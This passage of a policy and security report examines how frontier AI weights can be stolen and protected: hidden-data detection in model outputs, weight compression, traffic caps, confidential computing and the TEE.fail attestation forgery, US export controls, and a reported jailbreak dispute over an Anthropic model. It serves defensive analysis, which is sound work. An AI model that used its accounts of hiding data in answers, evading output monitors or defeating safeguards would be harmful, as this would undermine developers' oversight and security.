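The paper gives two false-positive rates for this result. The abstract puts the rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. The lower figure is more likely to be correct because the charts show the rate in percent. At that rate, about one in 20 honest 500-token answers would contain a falsely flagged token, compared with nearly all of them at 1 percent. At either rate, a provider couldn't treat a single flagged token as proof of theft. It would have to add up the evidence for each account or machine, and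 Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to do this. The provider could then slow down a suspicious account, isolate a server, or hold back an answer and generate it again.

As with return requests for chips, a random sample is enough to find widespread cheating. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden data, 460 checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The method does rely on several assumptions:

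- The trusted server runs the correct code and cannot leak the weights itself.
- The logs contain every outgoing message, exactly as the server sent it.
- The thief cannot predict or influence which messages the provider will check.
- The thief cannot influence the random numbers used to write the answers.
- Every outgoing message answers a real request, and the thief has no side channel, such as the timing of messages.

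These conditions are demanding because the thief in this scenario has already taken over the main servers. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the trusted server almost entirely offline, or using a version of the code from before the break-in. Their threat model lets outside customers choose the seed, which conflicts with their warning in an appendix that the protection weakens sharply if an attacker can choose it. A provider that wants this protection should therefore choose the seeds itself.

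It is also unclear how well the results carry over to the largest commercial models. Kimi K3 has more than 90 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Many providers speed up responses by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. The experiments did not include this technique, and some versions of it could let a thief hide more data.

### How far a thief can compress the weights

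Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could compress a model and still repair it with further training. They used two Qwen2 models and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression from 16 bits | Score after repair | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 56.5 |
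| 1.5 billion parameters | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 70.5 |

The claim of sixteenfold compression with little loss comes from the smaller model at 1.15 bits, where the factor is closer to 14. The larger model did much worse. At 1.5 bits it lost 22 points, almost half of its margin over random guessing, and scored below the uncompressed smaller model. At about 3 bits it did no better than a model compressed with an existing method.

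The comparison may be unfair because Brown and colleagues repaired the larger model with only 50 million tokens of training text, compared with 1 billion for the smaller one. More training might have recovered much of the larger model's loss. A billion tokens is only about 0.01 percent of the text used to train the original model, so a capable thief could train on that much.

Brown and colleagues also say that thieves could compress models as much as 100-fold. Their evidence is that the compressed weights of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 stayed numerically close to the originals, even at 0.1 bits per weight. They did not repair that model or test what it could do. Because the weights are small numbers, the error can also be small even if compression has lost most of the information. If the weights were independent and followed a bell curve, the best possible compression to 0.1 bits per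 weight would leave an average squared error equal to 87 percent of their variance. Real weights contain some patterns that a thief can exploit, but only a working model would show that they contain enough to make such compression useful.

The formula also has to account for any compression already applied to the file the thief finds. If the 1 TB file in the example is already at 4 bits per weight, like Kimi K3's, compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks it only 3.5-fold, and the theft takes 57 days instead of 12.5. A cautious developer might still plan for sixteenfold compression, because thieves' methods will probably improve.

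Developers can try to make weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a small model to resist compression, its compressed size grew by only 3 to 10 percent, which would add about a day to a 12-day theft. Forensic watermarks help trace a stolen copy but don't slow the theft.

### Compressing the honest answers

A developer can set a tighter cap on outgoing data if its real answers take up less space. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to shrink those answers.

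The most dependable compression method is lossless. The sender and receiver both run the same small language model, which predicts each token of the answer. Tokens to which the model assigns a high probability need very few bits. A general-purpose model compressed real chat texts to 18 percent of their original size, and versions adapted to the topic compressed them to about 10 percent. When the large model was first asked to rewrite its answer as briefly as possible, solutions to competition math problems shrank to 3 or 4 percent, but the user then receives the shorter text instead of the original answer.

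In the third method, a small model outside the guarded servers drafts an answer and asks ten yes-or-no questions about it. A stronger model inside answers them, so only ten bits have to leave the servers, and the small model then revises its draft. The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Haiku as the small model and Claude Opus as the stronger one. The table covers problems that Opus could solve but Haiku had got wrong. For comparison, Haiku also answered its own questions.

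| Test | Solved when Haiku answered itself | Solved when Opus answered |
|---|---|---|
| School math (GSM8K) | 19.1 percent | 23.3 percent |
| Geometry (MATH) | 28.1 percent | 37.3 percent |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 36.4 percent | 37.9 percent |
| Competition math (AIME) | 10.8 percent | 6.9 percent |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 6.5 percent | 7.9 percent |

Most of the improvement evidently came from Haiku checking its own work, not from the ten bits. Opus could also see the correct solution while answering, which it couldn't in real use. The method is therefore much less impressive than the title suggests. It also can't supply facts or calculations that the small model can't work out itself, and the researchers didn't test it on open-ended tasks such as advice.

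Compressing answers to a tenth of their size would let a developer cut a cap of 1 TB per day to 100 GB. A thief who could use all of the traffic would then need ten days instead of one to steal a 1 TB model. But compression doesn't simply multiply the delay from re-running answers by ten. Lossless compression leaves the number of tokens unchanged, so a thief who hides 0.08 bits in each token can still steal the same amount per day and would still need 200 days, not 2,000.

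Decompression is also difficult in practice because the receiver has to reproduce the sender's calculations exactly. The rounding differences that complicate re-running answers can garble all the text after the first error. Customers wouldn't have to decompress the text themselves, because the developer could do it on a less sensitive server outside the cap.

### What a cap does not cover

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack a developer. A cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building. At Anthropic, an employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. This makes it harder for one dishonest or hacked employee to steal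 the weights, but two people working together could still do it.

Smaller secrets also fit under any practical cap. RAND says an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into. In a separate report, RAND adds that the ideas behind new training methods can leak through conversations or visible screens. Encryption keys are even smaller, and if a thief has already copied an encrypted backup from a less secure server, only the key has to get past the cap. Hackers can also use a model without stealing it, and customers can train their own models on its answers.

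Developers have legitimate reasons to send weights to new data centers, cloud partners and backup storage, and each of these large transfers needs an exception to the cap. A hacker who can trigger an exception, or disguise a theft as an exempt transfer, avoids the cap. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore ban direct network connections between weight enclaves and have staff use encrypted drives to carry anything larger than the cap allows.

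That rule would make it hard to train one model across several data centers, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. The draft suggests that some kinds of training could work with one exchange of drives per day, but calls this speculative. It leaves open whether encrypted long-distance connections could ever be secure enough against a state.

A developer's cap on outgoing data does not protect copies of the weights held by a partner. RAND cites two leaks of leading models, one from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had already given the weights to selected outsiders, so a cap on their own servers would not have prevented either leak.

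## Encrypting weights and tying them to approved hardware

Meta and Mistral lost control of models they had shared with selected outsiders. A developer can reduce that risk by sending a partner only encrypted weights and releasing the key only to a chip and program it has approved. This approach, known as confidential computing, relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor and its memory. Even someone who controls the machine's operating system is not supposed to be able to read what is inside.

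Mathematicians have found ways to calculate with encrypted numbers, so the weights would never have to be decrypted, but these methods are not yet practical for large AI models.

### Releasing the key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how such a system could work. Pattern Labs is the security company now called Irregular.

1. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key on a key server.
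2. The developer sends the encrypted file over the internet or on drives. Anyone who copies it on the way gets only noise.
3. The partner's machine starts an approved loading program inside the protected environment. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, a public one that locks messages and a private one that unlocks them.
4. The hardware signs an attestation report containing the program's hash and the temporary public key.
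5. The key server checks the signature and the hash. If both are right, it locks the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The program unlocks the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The partner's equipment carries all the messages between the program and the key server, but the partner can't read the key because the private key never leaves the protected environment. If the partner alters the loading program, its hash changes and the key server refuses the request.

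The approved program can read the weights, so a bug or hidden function in it could leak them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that both sides audit the source code. Each side can then compile the program and check that the results are identical. A limit on outgoing data would still help if the auditors missed something.

The key server needs protection too. The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own key service, but a hacker who takes over the developer's administrator account there could change the access rules and decrypt the weights. The provider could technically do the same. A developer can run its own key server instead, but that is harder to build well. RAND's two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5, require the key to be created and stored inside the protected environment. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline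 except when an approved machine needs to load the weights.

### Withdrawing the key

A developer can withdraw access by removing a machine or program from the approved list. The machine then can't load the weights again, but if it is already running the model, it still has the decrypted weights in memory. Attestation is typically a one-time check at startup, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. To cut off a running model, a developer would need a loading program that erases the weights unless the key server regularly renews its permission. Developers also have to withdraw approval from outdated loading programs, because an attacker could use one with a known flaw to get the weights.

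These measures protect only copies whose key the developer controls. An unencrypted copy stolen from a training server or a backup will run on any suitable hardware without contacting the key server. To reduce this risk, a developer can destroy unencrypted copies after encrypting the model, or also run the training inside a protected environment.

A thief who has only the encrypted file can store it and wait for someone to leak the key or break the encryption. Changing the key after the theft doesn't help, because the stolen file still opens with the old key.

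### What current chips support

Nvidia's AI chips have supported confidential computing since the H100. They work with protected environments on the Intel or AMD processors that run the rest of the server. On the newer B200 and B300, the protection can cover up to eight chips in one server, including the links between them. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights are slightly too large for the usable memory of eight B200s, about 1.46 TB, but fit on eight B300s, which have about 2.3 TB.

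Larger models need more chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 protects a rack of 72 AI chips, according to VentureBeat. In October 2026 Nvidia extended support to racks of its Grace Blackwell generation, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026).

Protected training across many servers is less advanced. Verda, a European cloud provider, lists it as a future product and calls it a hard problem that the industry is still solving. For now, the technology is better suited to running a finished model in a partner's data center than to training a large one there.

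There are also gaps within a single server. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, explain that Nvidia's chips block unauthorized access to their own memory but do not encrypt it. On the B300, customers can't use attestation to verify the software that manages the network between the chips.

### What protection costs in speed

Protection slows computation only slightly if engineers adjust the software for it. The B200 figures below come from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), and the B300 figure comes from Yin and Wang.

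| Chips and task | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| One B200 running a model, adjusted software | Under 1 percent |
| Four B200s running a model, adjusted software | About 1.5 percent |
| Eight B200s running a model, adjusted software | About 3 percent |
| One B200 running a model, standard software | 35 to 39 percent |
| Eight B200s training a model | 10 to 13 percent |
| B300s running models, before adjustments | 13 to 27 percent |

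Calculations inside the AI chip run at almost full speed. The delay comes from the encrypted connections between the chip and the server's main processor and, when several AI chips share the work, between the chips themselves. Traffic between AI chips accounts for all of the training slowdown in the table. Yin and Wang found that the speed of a single connection between the main processor and an AI chip fell from 55 GB to 11 GB per second.

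Protection slows software most when it sends many small commands. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single step of text generation required about 181 commands and took 2.4 times as long with protection. Bundling the commands cut the slowdown to 4 percent. Loading a model can also be slow. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a model with 120 billion parameters, but 8.4 seconds after they rewrote the loading software.

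Both papers come from companies that work on confidential computing, and Yin and Wang ran most of their tests only once. Nvidia, which also has a commercial interest, reports speeds of up to 98 percent of normal. If these figures hold elsewhere, a developer running a model on 1,000 chips would need roughly 30 extra chips to make up for the slowdown, but could need more than 500 extra with unadjusted software.

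### Who uses it for weights

Google's Gemini models are one of the clearest examples. They are closed, but some customers want to run them in their own buildings. In 2025 Nvidia announced that confidential computing would let customers do this while protecting Google against unauthorized access. By April 2026, Gemini was available in preview on Blackwell chips, according to IT-Online's *Nvidid, Google Cloud partner on agentic and physical AI* (2026).

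Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* lists protecting its model weights as one aim of its work with Pattern Labs, but their paper sets out design principles and doesn't describe how Anthropic runs its own models. The developer Cohere uses the technology for a different purpose. Its *Security Model* focuses on preventing anyone, including Cohere, from reading customers' prompts and answers.

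Cloud providers are preparing for more demand. In October 2026 Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of leading models run them on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers and manage their own software there. Sina reports that Cohere plans to adopt it. CoreWeave, a large AI cloud company, already lets customers hold the keys to their stored data and require attestation before releasing a key. But CoreWeave says only that it "intends" to add protection for models in use, starting with selected servers.

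### Physical attacks

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat these protections. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of the same name, which uses a device placed between a server's memory and its main processor to record the encrypted data passing between them. The researchers built the device for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system.

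Intel's and AMD's server processors produce the same ciphertext whenever they encrypt the same data at the same memory address. Chuang and colleagues exploited these repetitions to work out secret keys, including one used to authenticate attestation reports on a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could forge reports. They could also present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own and run programs without any protection.

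A key server that accepted such a forged report would send the decryption key for the weights to an unprotected machine. The attacker would need to succeed only once, because the decrypted weights could then be copied without the key.

The manufacturers don't regard this as a flaw they have to fix. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such physical attacks remain outside what its technology is meant to stop. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). But it did release updates against a different attack that required physical access, according to its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*. Updates may not be enough against the TEE.fail attack. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel said it could not change the memory encryption on existing processors through a software update.

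*TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that tightly guarded data centers are better protected, since an attacker has to install a device in the machine. That should reassure a developer who trusts the company running the building. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, explains that the design guards against the cloud company's software but relies on the company not to tamper physically with the machines. A developer sending weights abroad may have to worry about such tampering, especially if the local government can order the company to cooperate. RAND's SL4 and SL5 also require protection against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD leave to whoever guards the servers.

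Chuang and colleagues suggest releasing keys only to individual processors known to be in secure places. A location check could help, but it wouldn't show whether someone had opened the server. Some attacks also work without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from an older AMD server processor.

### Locks that travel with the model

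In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE published a draft standard, Weight Custody Manifest, meant to let a developer set its own conditions for each copy of a model, whichever company hosts it. The developer signs a list of conditions, such as which hardware and software may decrypt the weights, and a key server releases the decryption key only to machines that meet them. The developer can withdraw access if the conditions change.

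OPAQUE says it tested the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The reference software passes all 91 tests in the public suite, but Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) notes that the tests use artificial evidence and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. They show that the standard's logic works but don't show that a particular server is secure. The standard also can't distinguish a genuine signature from one made with a stolen hardware key, so an attack like TEE.fail would still work.

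Other researchers have tried to make the weights themselves resist retraining, which could help even with open-weight models, where there is no key to withhold. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes simulating attacks while training a model and reports safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes to the fine-tuning could defeat such safeguards.

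Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may work better than trying to restrict access to it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, but they could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt. Resistance to retraining also doesn't stop a thief from running the model unchanged.

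### Lock-in and remote disabling

Imran Siddique, a senior executive at OPAQUE, says the new standard "protects the model from the customer." Customers may dislike this, because a hospital that runs a sealed model on its own servers could lose it at the next restart if the developer withheld the key, perhaps on a government's orders. Withholding the key is a narrower control than the chip permissions that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, because the hospital could still use its chips for other models, but it might have built its work around the sealed one.

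The customer also depends on the chipmakers. It can't move a sealed model to another brand of chip unless the developer approves the new hardware, and both customer and developer have to trust technology that outsiders can barely examine. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

Still, a sealed copy gives the customer more independence than the usual alternative of using a closed model over the internet, where the developer can cut off access at any moment. It also lets the customer keep sensitive data in its own building. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that the same protection can guard both users' questions and the developer's weights. This gives both sides a reason to keep it strong, although a single flaw could expose both the questions and the weights.

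A customer worried about being cut off could ask for a key server in its own country that guarantees access for an agreed period. The developer would then be unable to withdraw the model during that time, even if it discovered misuse.

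## When access counts as an export

A government can cut off a foreign customer by requiring an export license and then refusing to grant it, without touching a chip or a decryption key. But export law was written for goods, and a foreigner can receive software, knowledge or a chatbot's answers without anything passing through customs. Since January 2025 the US has tried to control closed model weights, access to two particular models, and the rental of AI chips. Customs officers could do little to enforce any of these measures, so the government had to rely on other people to notice violations.

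### Encryption, published code and deemed exports

In the early 1990s the US treated strong encryption software as a weapon. In 1994 the State Department ruled that Philip Karn, an engineer, could freely export a textbook with printed source code for encryption programs, but would need a license for a disk with the same code. Karn sued, and so did Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for Bernstein on free-speech grounds, then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case. The government loosened its export rules in January 2000, before the rehearing.

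The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* still distinguishes between book and disk. A printed book of encryption source code is exempt, while the same code in electronic form can be subject to the rules. Most other software and information is outside the regulations in any medium once someone has published it without limits on further sharing, for example on a public website. This exemption protects developers of open-weight models.

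US law also covers some knowledge that never leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to an engineer from India, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. Showing it to a permanent resident of the US is not a deemed export. Usually only the company and the engineer know that a deemed export has happened.

Encryption affects when a transfer counts as an export. Sending technology abroad with end-to-end encryption generally isn't an export, as long as nobody deliberately stores it in a country under an arms embargo. But the Bureau of Industry and Security requires authorization to release controlled technology by providing "access information," such as a password or key. If a developer sent encrypted controlled weights to a foreign partner, the legally important moment would be when the key server released the key.

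### The 2025 control on closed weights

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to the US export control list under the classification 4E091. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that made this change and is often called the AI Diffusion Rule, gave as one reason that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly.

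The control covered closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Reaching that threshold would take 32,000 H100s about 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed.

Exporting these weights to any country would have required a license, unless the recipient was a company based in the US or one of 18 allied countries and territories. Those companies could have stored the weights anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries if the building met certain security standards. BIS would normally have refused licenses for companies based elsewhere. The regulation, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also exempted regular employees of American and allied companies from the deemed-export requirement, so an American developer could have kept its foreign engineers.

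The security standards included limits on outgoing data. The company storing the weights had to work out how much data each interface needed to send and cap it at that amount. An interface through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering prompts. For a 1 TB model, that restriction would apply to any interface that could send more than about 5.5 GB per day.

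In the rule, BIS deliberately put no new restrictions on ordinary use through apps or application programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's software send requests to a model.

Open-weight models were also exempt, and so were closed models less capable than the best open one, even if their training had used more than 10^26 operations. A Chinese company could therefore have freed an American model from the control by publishing the weights of a more capable one. Requiring a license for a file that anyone can download would have achieved very little, so *The Open Weight Paradox* is too harsh when it compares the exemption to restricting access to a factory while posting the blueprints online. The control still covered closed models for as long as they were more capable than the best open one.

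A violation would have been hard to detect from outside. The developer knows how much computing it used, and a cloud provider can estimate the amount. BIS told cloud providers to ask certain foreign customers whether they planned to export the models they were training. But a finished model sent abroad in encrypted form looks like any other large transfer, so BIS would have depended on company records and informants. Because thieves would not have applied for licenses, the rule would mainly have affected where law-abiding companies stored their weights and how well they guarded them.

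BIS also claimed authority over closed models trained abroad on chips made with US technology, which looked even harder to enforce. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), the law firm Gibson Dunn expected this claim to cover nearly all closed models above the threshold, but doubted whether foreign developers would learn of it or accept it.

BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The formal repeal, which removed the 4E091 classification, came in November 2026 as part of the new rule on remote access to chips.

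### The order to Anthropic

In a letter on June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the US, including those who worked for Anthropic.

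This was an "is informed" letter, which lets the government privately tell a company that it needs a license, effective immediately and without a public comment period. Commerce had often used such letters to restrict exports of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

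Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows license requirements where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation doesn't readily explain why a customer in Canada would need a license.

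The dispute began when a US company, reportedly Amazon, told officials that it could jailbreak Fable, or get around the model's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

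Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday and disabled both models for every customer within hours, including Americans. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the company couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality. An internet address gives a rough location, and a payment card shows where the bank is, but neither shows whether a user in Ohio is a US citizen. Even a foreign passport wouldn't be conclusive, because its holder might be a US permanent resident.

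On June 26, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that he kept the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, after 18 days. CEPA, a think tank, describes this as the US lifting its export ban, and says the shutdown angered Europeans and hurt people who were using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

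Anthropic's logs would have recorded every request that broke the order, but not the sender's nationality. BIS could see neither the requests nor the senders' nationalities without the company's help. A complete shutdown was much easier to check, since anyone could test it by trying to use the models. The June 26 list was also easier to enforce than the original order, because Anthropic only had to know which organization an account belonged to.

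Four House members, two from each party, objected to the process. They asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same dangerous abilities. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. Other developers may therefore cooperate with official reviews even if the order's legal basis is weak.

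### Whether a reply is an export

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a developer probably doesn't export anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model in an American data center and receives an answer. A deemed export requires a release of technology or source code, and the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or code. In 2016 BIS explained that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

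BIS had also treated cloud services this way for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Critics of the order take this as a sign that BIS doesn't already have that authority. The bill is some evidence for their view but doesn't prove it, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

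Rozenshtein sets out a more promising argument for the government, based on the model's answers instead of the model itself. The 2018 act defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. If a model writes working code for a cyberattack, that code might qualify as technology, and the user has certainly received it. The government then wouldn't have to show that using a model releases its weights.

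But most answers contain nothing of the kind, and Lutnick named the two models in his letter but didn't say which controlled items their answers could help someone develop or use. The regulations also use "required" instead of "necessary," and define it narrowly. To justify a ban on every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't separate the dangerous answers from the harmless ones. Whether it could show this depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides disputed.

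The government could also argue that access amounts to a slow transfer of the model, because foreign companies can use its answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison works well for foreigners inside the US but is weaker for those abroad, because sending controlled object code to another country is still an export.

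Anthropic could have argued that the models were exempt because it had already offered them to the public. That argument looks doubtful, since the company had sold access to the models but had not published their weights. The exemption might fit some of the models' answers better.

The government could also use sanctions law. US sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials," which could include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a temporary classification for models with specified technical characteristics. Developers would then know in advance which models were covered, but BIS would still have to show that remote access is an export.

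An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the order on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. As the current rules are worded, the critics have the better case against a ban on all access, but the government can plausibly argue for controlling particular dangerous answers. Congress could settle much of the dispute by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

The European Union's rules depend more on where people are than on their nationality. Under its Dual-Use Regulation of 2021, exporting includes sending controlled software or technology electronically to someone outside the EU, or making it available to them that way. The EU has no general equivalent of the deemed-export rule, although it separately restricts some technical assistance, including to visitors from outside the EU, when it risks contributing to certain military uses. A company in Paris can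 therefore usually show controlled technology to a Chinese employee in its office without an export license, but may need one to put the same files on a server for a colleague in Shanghai.

If the US had based its June order only on location, Anthropic could have blocked foreign internet addresses and kept serving people in the US. Some users abroad would have got around the block with a virtual private network, which makes traffic appear to come from another country. But investigators could have tested the block from abroad, while nobody outside a company can test whether it recognizes its users' citizenship. The EU's phrase "making available" may fit remote access better than the American "release," though a developer could argue that it makes only the answers available, not the software.

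### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Before November 2026, US rules generally kept Chinese companies from buying advanced AI chips, but not from renting them in other countries, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. The engineers who carried hard drives to Malaysia used this gap. A new BIS rule, in force since November 19, closes much of it by making an export license for the chips depend on who will use them.

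An exporter now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate total processing performance," or TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China, Russia or Iran. The data center can be anywhere outside the US.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is

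1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The number of H100s that reaches the limit is then

12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96

A data center can therefore offer 757 H100s before the rule applies, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750. The AI Diffusion Rule's chip limits were much higher.

| Limit | TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
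|---|---|---|
| Remote access through one data center or several linked ones, 2026 rule | 12 million | 758 |
| Chips one company could receive per year without a license, 2025 rule | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Standard allocation for a country over three years, 2025 rule | 790 million | 50,000 |

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the old threshold for model weights, which was 10^26 operations. A customer can't easily avoid the limit by splitting a large training run between sites, because BIS counts data centers together if they share work "as a unified whole." Renting 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centers might be allowed. That would suit a company that wants to run finished models or train several small ones.

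The rule also covers chips that have already left the US. If a data center in Malaysia starts renting its chips to a Chinese company above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer that needs authorization. Data centers that already provided such access must get a license by mid-February 2027 to continue. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that an operator can be liable even if it had no part in importing the chips. The firm also thinks the rule can apply when a permitted customer uses the chips to train or provide models for a Chinese company.

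An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those used by online shops and social media companies, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The same chips could also train a chatbot, and BIS would probably need the operator's records to find out whether they had.

BIS added a separate license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because it considers the risk of diversion higher there. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports on the buyers, chips and quantities. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires licenses for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions involving only preapproved organizations.

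Exporters are now supposed to obtain records of how a foreign data center checks its customers and their direct and indirect owners. National Law Review (2026) explains that if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. WilmerHale adds that BIS would presume the exporter knew of a violation, so exporters can't protect themselves by not asking.

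The rule has a firmer legal basis than the June order in one respect, because the chips are physical goods and BIS has long restricted exports according to their use. That basis is weaker for chips already installed abroad, where the only change may be a new customer. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, and it had asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. The government was also divided over whether to issue the rule, and BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it.

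The data center's operator is in the best position to notice a violation. It can tell from its bills and logs how many chips each customer rents and for how long, which is easier to measure than a user's citizenship. But these records don't necessarily show who owns the customer. The Chinese company in the hard-drive case, for example, rented its servers through a Malaysian company. An operator might find the true owner only by tracing payments or requesting documents from several countries, and it has a commercial reason not to investigate too closely.

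BIS sees much less, and location checks under the Chip Security Act wouldn't show who is using a chip. The Malaysian government may soon know more, because its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Those figures could expose an operator that has far more chips than it declared, but BIS would still need customer records to find out whether a Chinese company was renting them.

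## Copying abilities through a model's answers

A Chinese developer that can't rent enough advanced chips under the November rule can still train its own model on a large number of answers from someone else's model, without needing that model's weights. This is called distillation, and developers regularly use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is over secretly distilling a competitor's model.

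### From questions to a trained model

Researchers call the model that answers the teacher and the model that learns the student. The process has four steps:

1. The developer chooses questions, such as programming problems with tests that check each answer automatically.
2. A program sends the questions to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the teacher's step-by-step reasoning.
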